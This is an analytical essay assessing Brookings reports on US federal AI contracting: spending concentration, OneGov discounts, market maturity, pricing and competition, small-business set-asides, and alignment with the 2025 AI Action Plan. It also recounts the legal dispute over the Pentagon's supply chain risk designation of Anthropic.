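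AI use is also concentrated in a few agencies, though much less than potential value is. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the listed uses in each of the three years. In 2025, the average large agency had 211 uses and the average small one had five. These figures exclude the Defense Department.

### How agencies can use AI without spending much

Among the more than 1,600 AI uses listed in 2025 with information on who developed them, agencies' own staff built about 37% without contractors. The share falls to 28% for systems in full deployment. Staff salaries don't appear in contract records, so a count like the 2026 report's leaves out all of these projects.

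Agencies can also buy AI at very low prices. Under a programme called OneGov, GSA negotiates software prices for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered its Claude models for $1. Purchases this small generally don't appear in the public contract records, so a department could give thousands of employees a chatbot without adding anything to a count of AI spending.

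GSA has since extended the programme. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*, reported in August that the agency had already agreed to prolong some deals and was working on new ones. In October it signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland firm called (US)AI, as Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported. The firm will discount its software licences and pilot projects until 30 September 2028. (GSA's own AI platform has the confusingly similar name USAi.)

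The $1.6 billion in savings is larger than the potential value of all the civilian contracts in the 2026 report combined. It doesn't measure hidden AI spending, because OneGov also covers other software, and agencies that took a chatbot for $1 might never have paid the full price. Still, it suggests that discounts could hide a good part of civilian agencies' AI use. The discounts could also distort later counts. If the companies return to normal prices when the deals end, civilian AI spending would jump even if nobody used the tools more.

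Cheap licences remove only some of the obstacles to wider use, and Brookings found that agencies also have too few people who understand AI. Agencies have posted more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and under 3% of the listings mentioned AI skills. Such listings peaked at 318 in 2024, but agencies posted 160 for full-time roles between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026. The administration's staff cuts may also have removed recent hires, who were easier to dismiss because they were still on probation.

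Several government technologists told Brookings that pilot projects succeeded when a supervisor allowed room to experiment. Many officials don't allow it, in part because they have more urgent uses for their money. The budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies must guess what AI will be able to do when the fiscal year starts. If they want to learn from users, they may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information the government collects from the public. Approval can take six to nine months.

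Public distrust is another problem. Brookings cites polling in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Agencies have given them some reason for concern. The budget office requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where AI is the main basis for an important decision, but in 2025 more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about those safeguards.

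### Security and freedom

Denford and colleagues accept that concentrating AI spending in defense can bring greater national security, but they want readers to weigh this against its drawbacks "in terms of individual freedom and the waging of war". They give the argument only a few lines. They seem to assume that military AI makes the country safer, that the same technology makes it easier to watch citizens or kill without human judgement, and that both effects grow as defense receives a larger share of the money.

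The last assumption is the weakest, because the department's share depends partly on what everyone else spends. If civilian agencies doubled their AI budgets, the defense share would fall even though the military had the same systems as before. The department's total spending would be a better measure, but still a crude one, since it combines surveillance and targeting with things like maintenance schedules.

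Agencies that spend comparatively little on AI can also use it in ways that threaten freedom. In the 2025 inventories, the Justice Department listed 170 law enforcement uses and the Department of Homeland Security listed 86. Nine of the Justice Department's law enforcement uses lost their stricter risk classification between 2024 and 2025. A reader who looked only at the largest contracts would miss these uses, even though the two departments have far more power over people in the United States than most of the military does.

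The case for watching spending closely is stronger for defense than for civilian agencies. Civilian agencies have to list their AI uses in the inventories, though some do it badly. The Defense Department is exempt and keeps some of its AI work secret, so contracts are among the few public signs of what it is doing.

Security and freedom also probably don't always conflict. An unreliable autonomous weapon could both kill the wrong people and lose a battle. This point came up in the dispute that Denford and colleagues chose as their example.

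### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held one of the four $200 million agreements that the Defense Department signed with AI companies in July 2025. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

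Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't directly see how the department used its models.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough on surveillance, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

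Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

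Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, this was the first time the government had publicly given the label to an American company.

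CGTN also quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that control of the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Many people who dislike autonomous weapons could agree, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic or which uses it forbids.

The department's formal case was about reliability. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the reasons: Anthropic had refused the new term, it could change the model and its safeguards, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael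 wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged the designation made under section 3252, a defense procurement law, in the federal court in San Francisco. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that law.

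The San Francisco court temporarily blocked the government-wide ban in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". MeriTalk explained that this left Anthropic barred from defense contracts but free to work with other agencies. Contractors could still use Claude outside their work for the Pentagon.

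Denford and colleagues overstate the effect of the label. In May, they wrote that it was "effectively ending the federal government's work with Anthropic beyond just the Pentagon", but by then the wider ban had been on hold for almost two months.

Judge Rita Lin gave her full decision in San Francisco on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair process and had misapplied section 3252. The government had earlier claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside military systems, but it had since backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials didn't trust the company. Lin found even this hard to believe, because the department had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after the designation and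 told it "we are very close here".

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that motive doesn't matter. Anthropic said it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't keep using old versions forever. They also rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

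The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, pointed out that the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate, deceptive interference, but Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not allow.

Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But the judges disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin relied on what officials said and did at the time, including their complaints about the company's "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the contract dispute. Hegseth may well have had both motives, since the department had wanted the new term for months before the argument became public.

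Nobody disputed that the department could have bought its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have been enough to remove Claude, because contractors such as Palantir had built it into their products. That is probably the best practical argument for a formal exclusion, though it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

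The majority's reasoning could also reach well beyond one company. Every AI developer that retrains its models can change how they behave, so Anthropic was mainly distinguished by its refusal. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The technology industry association CCIA objected on similar grounds in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which calls the added uncertainty a problem for contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary when the act's legislative history pointed to different threats.

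Denford and colleagues expect "many more such situations", but they may be wrong if the ruling stands, because companies that have seen what happened to Anthropic have a strong reason to give in quietly. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised these concerns. Fewer public disputes would mean only that vendors had stopped objecting, and the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons would remain unresolved.

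On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appeared not to have decided by early December. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal.

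The department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. Its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days of 6 March, or by 2 September. The work seems to have taken longer, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described it as unfinished on 11 September. Any new contracts for the replacements could count as growth in the next Brookings report, even where the department is paying again for something it already had.

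## Whether the market has matured

Denford and colleagues judge the federal AI market by a test they say they set in 2022. In their view, a maturing market would attract large firms and produce large fixed-price contracts. They found signs of both in the 2026 batch, but also many vendors with only one or two contracts, so they concluded that the market has "not reached full maturity".

The 2022 report contains only half of this test. Brookings predicted then that large firms would quickly win much more AI work, but neither that report nor the 2024 one mentions fixed prices. The 2022 report's other sign of maturity was a move from research towards hardware and software. Larson and colleagues thought this move had begun by 2024, because sector 51, which includes software, had grown to about half of new potential value. But most of that value probably came from agreements for preparing data,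 which is a service. The 2026 report repeats the 2024 industry figures, so it can't show whether agencies have since moved from research to products.

### The large vendors

The prediction about large firms seems correct at first. Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC are among the top vendors by potential value in the 2026 batch, while small firms dominated the first batch.

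However, some large firms were in the market from the start. The 2022 report listed Booz Allen, Accenture, IBM, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon among the vendors, and described them as still looking for places where AI could fit. Booz Allen advertises that Deltek ranked it first by AI obligations in fiscal 2022 to 2024, when it worked for seven departments. Those years include the whole second Brookings batch, in which Larson and colleagues saw larger firms only beginning to enter the market. Large firms may already have been doing much of the government's AI work under contracts that the keyword search missed.

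Booz Allen and SAIC also lead in federal IT generally. In February 2026 GSA named the first 43 companies on Alliant 3, the successor to the IT contract that carried most of GovWin's AI total. According to Bloomberg Government's *Legacy IT Vendors Command Spots on New GSA Alliant 3 Contract* (2026), 23 of them had received 92.5% of the spending on the old contract since fiscal 2018, led by Booz Allen, CACI and SAIC. When agencies add AI to services they already buy from such firms, the firms move up an AI ranking without entering a new market. For example, Host lists a Booz Allen order worth up to $1.6 billion among the biggest defense AI contracts of fiscal 2025. The order is for intelligence analysis of weapons of mass destruction, and data science is one part of the work.

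MITRE is a non-profit that runs federally funded research centers, and it generally may not compete with companies for other federal work. The Defense Department has relied on it since the 1950s. Its high rank is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is attracting large companies. By the 2022 report's standard, heavy use of a research organisation would be a sign of immaturity.

Palantir is the best example of a large firm entering the market, since it had no contracts in the first batch and the most potential contract value in the second. But the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir replaced 75 existing awards, partly to avoid reseller fees, and some of those awards presumably belonged to resellers. Combining them would make Palantir look more dominant even if soldiers kept using the same software.

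Palantir has also done well under a purchasing method meant partly to attract new vendors. In fiscal 2025 it won 40% of the unclassified money the Defense Department obligated through "commercial solutions openings", a simplified way to buy innovative technology. But that was only $27 million, and $19.6 million of it came from a single award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026).

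### Firms with one or two contracts

In the 2026 batch, 87% of vendors have one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues call this "the sign of a healthy and still evolving market", but in their conclusion they treat it as evidence that the market is still at an early stage. In 2022 they described a similar pattern as fragmentation.

The share of vendors with only one or two contracts has barely changed, from at least 88% in the 2022 report to 87% in 2026. The 2022 report covers 307 vendors with 474 contracts for professional, scientific and technical services. Of these vendors, 245 had one contract each, and the other 62 had 229 between them. AI Solutions had at least 66 of those 229 and two other firms had at least six each, which leaves at most 151 for the remaining 59 firms. Because each of the 59 had at least two contracts, at most 33 of them could have had three or more. Including the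 three largest, that makes at most 36 of the 307 vendors.

The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a young market can be healthy. (The word "healthy" also appeared in 2022, describing the close ties between agencies and nearby vendors.) But a figure that stayed the same while the market supposedly matured is a poor measure of maturity.

Having many small sellers is also normal in federal contracting, so it does not by itself show that the AI market is experimental. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026) counts nearly 95,000 companies with less than $50 million each in contract obligations in fiscal 2025. Together they accounted for $124 billion of the $810 billion total, an average of about $1.3 million each.

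The counting rule probably adds to the effect. A firm with 30 federal contracts, only one of which mentions AI, looks like a single-contract vendor in the Brookings data. A firm like Tidewater, with one parent contract and dozens of orders, also looks like one if the search finds only the parent contract.

### Fixed prices and prices set by each order

Denford and colleagues report that "an increasing number of contracts" have a firm fixed price, and infer that agencies and vendors now understand the work well enough to price it confidently. But the number would have risen anyway, because the third batch has more than three times as many contracts as the second. A rise in the share of contracts with fixed prices would be better evidence.

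Even a higher fixed-price share could have a legal cause. Subpart 12.2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rules, normally requires agencies to pay fixed prices for commercial products and services, though they can sometimes pay for services by the hour. An agency that switches from custom software to a commercial product will therefore usually switch to a fixed price too. In spring 2025 the president also ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable.

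A fixed price for a commercial product shows that the vendor knows what to charge, but the agency may still not know what it needs. The Coastal Survey could buy 500 chatbot licences at a fixed price just to find out whether its staff have any use for them. Still, a commercial product is a sign of maturity among vendors. The Department of Homeland Security could buy a facial-matching licence for airports at a fixed price because a vendor had a finished product to sell.

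Officials are much less confident about costs than the Brookings inference suggests. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said AI costs were hard to understand. Staff on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, said buyers often budget for training a model and forget the computing needed to run it. GSA chose to pay by use for its USAi platform because it expected most employees to use it lightly. GSA was also testing whether new versions of models justified their often much higher prices.

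The Brookings analysis treats "order-dependent" contracts, which hold most of the potential value, as a sign that the market has not matured. It says agencies probably want the flexibility to experiment. But the label describes a contract's legal form, not how well anyone understands the work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.5* allows any suitable pricing method under an indefinite-delivery contract, including firm fixed prices. Tidewater's parent contract could count as order-dependent even though its second order had a fixed price.

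The same rules say that officers should use an indefinite-quantity contract only when they expect a recurring need, though they don't know how much they will need or when. The Air Force Research Laboratory has contracts of this kind for hotel rooms, a routine purchase. An agency could still use one to try out AI, as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center planned to do when it signed up 79 vendors for testing. The orders would show which it was doing, since a trial might consist of a few small orders that then stop, while regular use would produce repeated orders for the same thing.

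Contracts that reimburse a vendor's costs are a better sign of uncertainty, because agencies use them when they can't estimate costs well enough to fix a price. But the Defense Department has long used them to develop new aircraft, even though the military aircraft industry is mature.

### Awards without competition

Most contracts in the 2026 batch went through some form of competition. In many cases the agency first excluded certain firms, as it does when it reserves a contract for small businesses, and let the rest compete. A significant number of contracts had no competition. Denford and colleagues think the agencies probably believed that only one firm could do the work, and take this as a sign of an immature market.

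This is a reasonable guess for some contracts, but the law also gives agencies other reasons to skip competition, including one under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Firms in the programme compete for a first award to test an idea and may then win a second to develop it. Later work based on that research is called Phase III and is funded from outside the programme. The law tells agencies to give Phase III awards to the firms that developed the technology wherever practicable, and lets them do so "without further justification" and without a new competition.

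GAO's *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling on a disputed purchase, shows how an agency can turn to a single firm in a market with plenty of vendors. The Air Force wanted a portable surveillance system to protect remote bases. Fourteen vendors answered its first request for information, and ten answered a second. It then asked only two of them, Clear Align and Anduril, for offers. When a competitor, Digital Force, protested, the Air Force cancelled both requests for offers and asked Clear Align alone. It treated the purchase as Phase III work because a camera in Clear Align's system drew on optics research the programme had funded years earlier. Digital Force protested again, arguing that it and others already sold suitable systems. GAO rejected the second protest because the law requires a link between the earlier research and the product but doesn't require proof that nobody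 else can supply one.

The surveillance system wasn't described as an AI purchase, but the programme also funds AI. Deltek found that small firms won $1 billion of AI awards through this programme and a related one from fiscal 2022 to 2024, nearly a fifth of all the AI obligations it counted. The Army's $40.3 million contract for scouting AI technology was a Phase III award.

It is hard to say how many of the uncompeted contracts in the Brookings data are Phase III awards. According to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), the department has no systematic way of tracking them, and the label may appear only in a contract's description or an internal note. These awards have no limit on value, and a firm can receive them even after it no longer qualifies as a small business. They may also become more common, because the programmes'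 new legislation requires agencies to train contracting officers in making Phase III awards without competition, according to GovWin's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorized*.

Agencies also skip competition when they renew software that only one company sells. Such a renewal may be a sign of maturity, because the agency has tried the product and wants to keep it. It can also mean that the agency can't easily switch to another product. Officials running Maven, the Defense Department's image-analysis programme, told GAO that they had struggled to work out which data and software rights they needed so that other companies could compete for later contracts.

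Uncompeted contracts are common across the Defense Department. GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025) shows that the department competed only about 56% of its contract dollars in fiscal 2024, compared with 84% at civilian agencies. The department accounts for at least 85% of the AI obligations in the 2026 report, so if agencies bought AI the way they buy everything else, they would have awarded about 40% of that money without competition. Only a share well above 40% would suggest that AI contracting is unusual.

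### Experiments and everyday use

In 2024 the authors saw a shift from experimentation to implementation, but in May 2026 they wrote that the government was still experimenting. A month later, a Brookings article on the officials who coordinate AI across agencies described a move "from strategic planning to more operational contracts".

These statements can all be true if they apply to different parts of the market. A few large programmes could be in everyday use and take most of the money, while most contracts are still trials. Dawson and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that big firms are expanding AI systems across whole organisations while smaller ones innovate "at the edges".

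GAO's cases fit this reading. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases, and estimated the full cost of keeping the system running. Other projects ended at the trial stage. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has also retired both of its AI systems in GAO's sample, one for assessing storm damage and one for disaster planning. In total, agencies have dropped or retired three of the 13 acquisitions in the sample, which GAO didn't choose to be representative.

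GAO also describes agencies as experimenting with how to buy AI. An office may use a chatbot every day and still not know whether to pay per employee or per question. One senior GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves.

This reading makes the conclusions compatible, but the evidence for the 2024 conclusion is still weak. Larson and colleagues relied mainly on 251 contracts with no money obligated. Many of these were probably agreements for testing AI and preparing data, which agencies do before they put AI to use.

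A bigger weakness is that almost any result can fit the authors' account. They read large vendors as maturity and small ones as health, and fixed prices as confidence and flexible ones as useful experimentation. A stricter test would say in advance what would count against maturity. Agencies might let most AI contracts end without buying the product again, for instance, or leave most of the value of their large contracts unused. The leading vendors might change completely from one batch to the next, as they nearly did between 2022 and 2024, when only one firm stayed in the top ten. (That example is weaker than it looks, because the top vendor in the first batch was probably there because of its name.)

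Another good test would be the balance between spending on research and on finished products. The best available figures suggest the market has not matured, at least for small firms. Deltek found that agencies obligated $1.1 billion to small firms for AI research and development in fiscal 2022 to 2024, compared with $585 million for information technology. It expects technology's share to grow as agencies put more AI into use.

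### Small firms and set-asides

About 34% of the contracts in the 2026 batch were set-asides for small businesses. Agencies reserved only 12 of the 1,743 for small firms owned by service-disabled veterans, and one for women-owned small businesses. The analysis also lists a second women-owned category with one contract, without explaining the difference. Denford and colleagues warn that ignoring these firms "may be a mistake".

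These figures count the contracts that agencies reserved for a class of firms, not the contracts those firms won. Suppose a woman who is a disabled veteran owns Tidewater, and Tidewater won a contract that the Coastal Survey had reserved for small businesses in general. A count of set-asides would record one contract for small businesses and none for women or veterans. If Tidewater had won in open competition, the count would be zero for all three groups. Dawson and colleagues blur this distinction when they write in their blog post that only one contract "went to" a women-owned small business.

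The Small Business Administration (SBA) instead classifies awards by the firm that won them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Small Business Contracting Goals* explains that the SBA's yearly scorecards credit an award to every category the winning firm belongs to. Tidewater's contract would therefore count three times. The scorecard results (SBA, 2025) are very different from the Brookings figures.

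| Class of firm | Share of AI contracts reserved for the class, 2026 batch | Share of all federal contract dollars won by the class, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | About 34% | 28.8% |
| Service-disabled veterans' small businesses | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Women-owned small businesses | 0.06% | 5.0% |

The columns measure different things, so the gaps between them don't show that veteran-owned and women-owned firms do worse in AI than elsewhere. They may well do worse, but showing that would take a count of the AI contracts they won. Deltek's data show that these firms do win AI work. The largest awards Deltek lists are $8 million to a veteran-owned firm for automating clerical tasks and $4 million to a women-owned firm for marketing and AI services at a Coast Guard recruiting center.

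Denford and colleagues also mention the "limited representation" of minority-owned firms. Deltek found that firms in the 8(a) programme, which is for owners the government considers socially and economically disadvantaged, received 87% more AI money than veteran-owned firms, women-owned firms and firms in poor areas combined. The 8(a) firms' largest awards were three orders worth $17 million, which the Food and Drug Administration gave to one company without competition. The order ending diversity programmes can't explain most of the low counts, because more than half of the period covered by the 2026 report came before it.

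Small-business status can also obscure a large firm's involvement. Host describes 1CyberForce, one of ten vendors on a Treasury cybersecurity agreement, as a small-business joint venture between ECS and a smaller partner. ECS is one of the five large vendors that Dawson and colleagues say dominate the AI market.

Small firms have done comparatively well in AI. Deltek credits them with about 35% of AI obligations in fiscal 2022 to 2024, more than their share of all federal contracting, and their AI awards grew by 16% a year. But those figures end before fiscal 2025, when agencies spent $171.5 billion with small vendors, 3% less than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Spending With Small Vendors Dropped, Missed Goals* (2026). SBA (2026) reported that awards to 8(a) firms fell by $1.5 billion, the largest drop in over ten years.

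The number of small vendors has been falling for much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Contract Consolidation Is Again Shrinking Civilian Supplier Base* (2025) reports that 51,632 small businesses sold to civilian agencies in fiscal 2025, down 4%, the 14th annual decline in 15 years. Bloomberg Law's *Number of New Civilian Vendors Falls 22% as Contract Funds Dip* (2025) reports that about 5,400 companies sold to civilian agencies for the first time in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, 22% fewer than a year earlier.

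Deltek warns that OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide software deals, could leave small firms with fewer chances to sell AI. If the next Brookings report shows large vendors with a bigger share of the AI market, the cause may be this wider consolidation of federal buying rather than a change in AI itself.

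## Whether the contracts follow the AI Action Plan

Denford and colleagues treat federal AI spending in 2026 as "presumably under the direction of" the AI Action Plan, and they searched the contracts for evidence of its three pillars. But most of the plan has little to do with what agencies buy, and the plan came out after most of the period they studied.

### What the plan asks for

The Trump administration issued the *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists recommended actions under 30 headings and usually names the officials who should carry them out. It sets no target for how much agencies should spend on AI.

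Half of the headings belong to the pillar called "Accelerate AI Innovation". It tells officials to look for regulations that hold AI back, and to consider limiting AI funding for states with obstructive rules. It also covers freely downloadable models, scientific data, retraining for workers and research into how AI systems work. According to the plan, slow adoption by large organisations had become a bigger obstacle than any lack of good AI, which is why the pillar includes the government's own purchases.

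"Build American AI Infrastructure" is mainly about faster permits for data centers, a stronger electricity grid, domestic chip factories and enough skilled workers to build everything. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" would have the government keep advanced chips from adversaries, test powerful models for national security risks, and help American companies sell packages of chips, models and software to allies.

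A handful of the AI Action Plan's actions directly concern federal buyers. When agencies buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots, they should contract only with developers who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". GSA should create a "procurement toolbox" that lets any agency choose easily among several models. Agencies should also, as far as practicable, give every employee whose work could benefit access to such models.

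Under the AI Action Plan, the Defense Department should work out which AI skills its staff need, set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and choose priority tasks to automate. It should also sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency, and turn the Senior Military Colleges into centers for AI research and training. Under the plan's infrastructure pillar, it should help write standards for data centers that can withstand attacks by foreign states.

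Some of these actions would probably lead to contracts that mention AI. Others would mostly take up staff time, at least at first. For instance, work on the proving ground begins with deciding what it needs.

### Direction, match and cause

A contract could follow the plan in three senses. In the weakest, spending moves in the plan's general direction. In a stronger sense, the contract matches one of the plan's specific actions. In the strongest, the plan caused the spending.

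Suppose the Coastal Survey signed its contract with Tidewater in 2024. The contract would fit the plan's general aim of increasing agencies' use of AI, but it wouldn't match any specific action, and the plan can't have caused it because the contract came first. Now suppose the agency bought chatbot licences for its whole staff in October 2025. That would match the action on access to language models, but showing that the plan caused the purchase would still require finding out whether the agency would have bought the licences anyway.

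A purchase can also match the plan closely without resulting from it. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's agreements for testing AI systems fit the plan's goal of improving AI evaluation, but they date from 2022, before the plan was published.

Denford and colleagues don't say which sense they mean. Their evidence is about direction, since they don't link any contract to an action in the plan. They could have tried, for example by searching their list of 1,743 descriptions for the proving ground or for emergency access to computing.

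### Innovation

The Brookings analysis calls the innovation pillar "strongly supported" because of the growth in the number of contracts, their value and the types of contract in use.

The growth in number and value shows that spending moved in the plan's direction, even though the published percentages are unreliable. But it is weak evidence that the contracts follow this plan in particular. The 2024 report also found rapid growth, in contracts that agencies had signed almost two years before the plan or earlier. By the same reasoning, those contracts would have strongly supported the plan too.

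The variety of contract types is weaker evidence that agencies are following the plan. The authors think that agencies' "creative use" of different contracts implies that they are finding what works best for them. But the types named in the 2026 report, such as cost-sharing and cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, are standard forms. Earlier in the report, the authors interpret these cost-based contracts as a likely sign of an immature market. The plan also doesn't call for variety, and its procurement toolbox is meant to bring "uniformity across the Federal enterprise".

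The Brookings analysis also describes the innovation pillar as a push to remove regulations and contracting practices that hold AI back. Contract totals don't measure whether those barriers have been removed. A list of the rules agencies had dropped, and of the purchases that became possible as a result, would be a much better test.

The Brookings analysis mentions two "discordant notes", the very low numbers of contracts reserved for firms owned by disabled veterans and by women. These may be a real problem, but they don't show that the plan is failing to meet its own goals, because it has none for either group. The plan's only mention of diversity, equity and inclusion is a call to remove references to them from a set of federal guidelines on AI risk.

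Denford and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the limited representation of women-owned and minority-owned firms comes from Trump's order reversing diversity programmes or from older barriers to winning federal work. The set-aside counts are too small to settle the question. Only one or two contracts were reserved for women-owned firms, too few to compare before and after the order. Twelve were reserved for firms owned by disabled veterans. Even if nothing had changed, at least nine of those 12 would fall by chance in the 16 months before Trump took office about one time in nine. A monthly count of all the AI contracts such firms won would be more likely to reveal an effect.

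### Infrastructure and diplomacy

For infrastructure, Denford and colleagues say they can't work out how much federal money goes towards building data centers, so they use national figures instead. By one estimate, the United States had 4,011 data centers in March 2026, nearly eight times as many as any other country, and demand should triple by 2030. They expect data centers to become a substantial item in the federal budget.

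These figures don't show whether federal contracts follow the plan. They cover the whole country, where private companies build most data centers for their own business. They are also a total at one moment, including buildings that are decades old, so they can't show what changed after July 2025.

In their IBM blog post, Dawson and colleagues nonetheless describe the infrastructure pillar as "also supported". They cite the same data center count and forecast, and add no evidence from contracts. The Brookings report's more cautious wording is better.

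This pillar would be hard to find in contract records anyway. An agency may not buy anything when it speeds up a permit or offers federal land to a developer. If it hires a builder for a computing center, a contracting officer would probably record the contract under construction, perhaps without using the term "AI". The part of the pillar that most clearly calls for federal purchases is secure computing for the military and intelligence agencies, and some of those contracts are presumably classified. The best public sign that the Defense Department wants to spend on such computing is its $46 billion request for AI infrastructure, but the request came after this batch of contracts.

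Denford and colleagues find it unclear whether the United States is providing any noticeable international leadership in AI practices and policies. They reason that most of the money goes to defense and that the country is unlikely to share military advances with others.

The premise is plausible, but the plan doesn't depend on sharing military AI. Its main proposal for allies is to sell them commercial technology. The Commerce Department would choose groups of companies, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. A loan to a foreign buyer of American chips would not appear as a federal AI contract. Much of the rest of the pillar is about denying technology to adversaries, so secrecy about weapons fits it quite well.

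The Commerce Department's own contracts might be more informative. The department has a leading role in exports, export controls and model testing, and it had the most potential AI contract value of any civilian agency Brookings named in June. Denford and colleagues don't discuss what those contracts were for.

### How much of the batch came after the plan

Dawson and colleagues also write that the plan "has dramatically accelerated federal investment" and that agencies responded with "unprecedented enthusiasm", but the dates make this causal claim hard to defend.

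The table shows how many months of the third batch came after each event that might have changed what agencies bought. The last column allows for the 90-day delay in defense records, which probably end in December 2025.

| Event | Months of the batch after it | Months of defense contracts after it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the batch, September 2023 | 30 | 27 |
| Trump takes office, January 2025 | 14 | 11 |
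| Budget office issues two memos on AI, April 2025 | 12 | 9 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 8 | 5 |
| New purchasing rules apply to new solicitations, end of September 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Guidance on "unbiased" AI, December 2025 | Under 4 | Under 1 |
| GSA's AI clause takes effect, October 2026 | 0 | 0 |

If agencies had signed contracts at a steady rate, about 360 of the 1,743, or one in five, would date from after the plan. The real number is probably higher, because agencies were buying more over time.

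The same growth makes the money hard to interpret. If spending had tripled every year since 2023, which is roughly the rate the batches imply, contracts from the last eight months would hold about 55% of the money simply because the trend had continued. So even if most of the $7.2 billion were in contracts signed after July 2025, that wouldn't show that the plan had worked. Faster growth after that month would be better evidence, but neither publication gives monthly figures.

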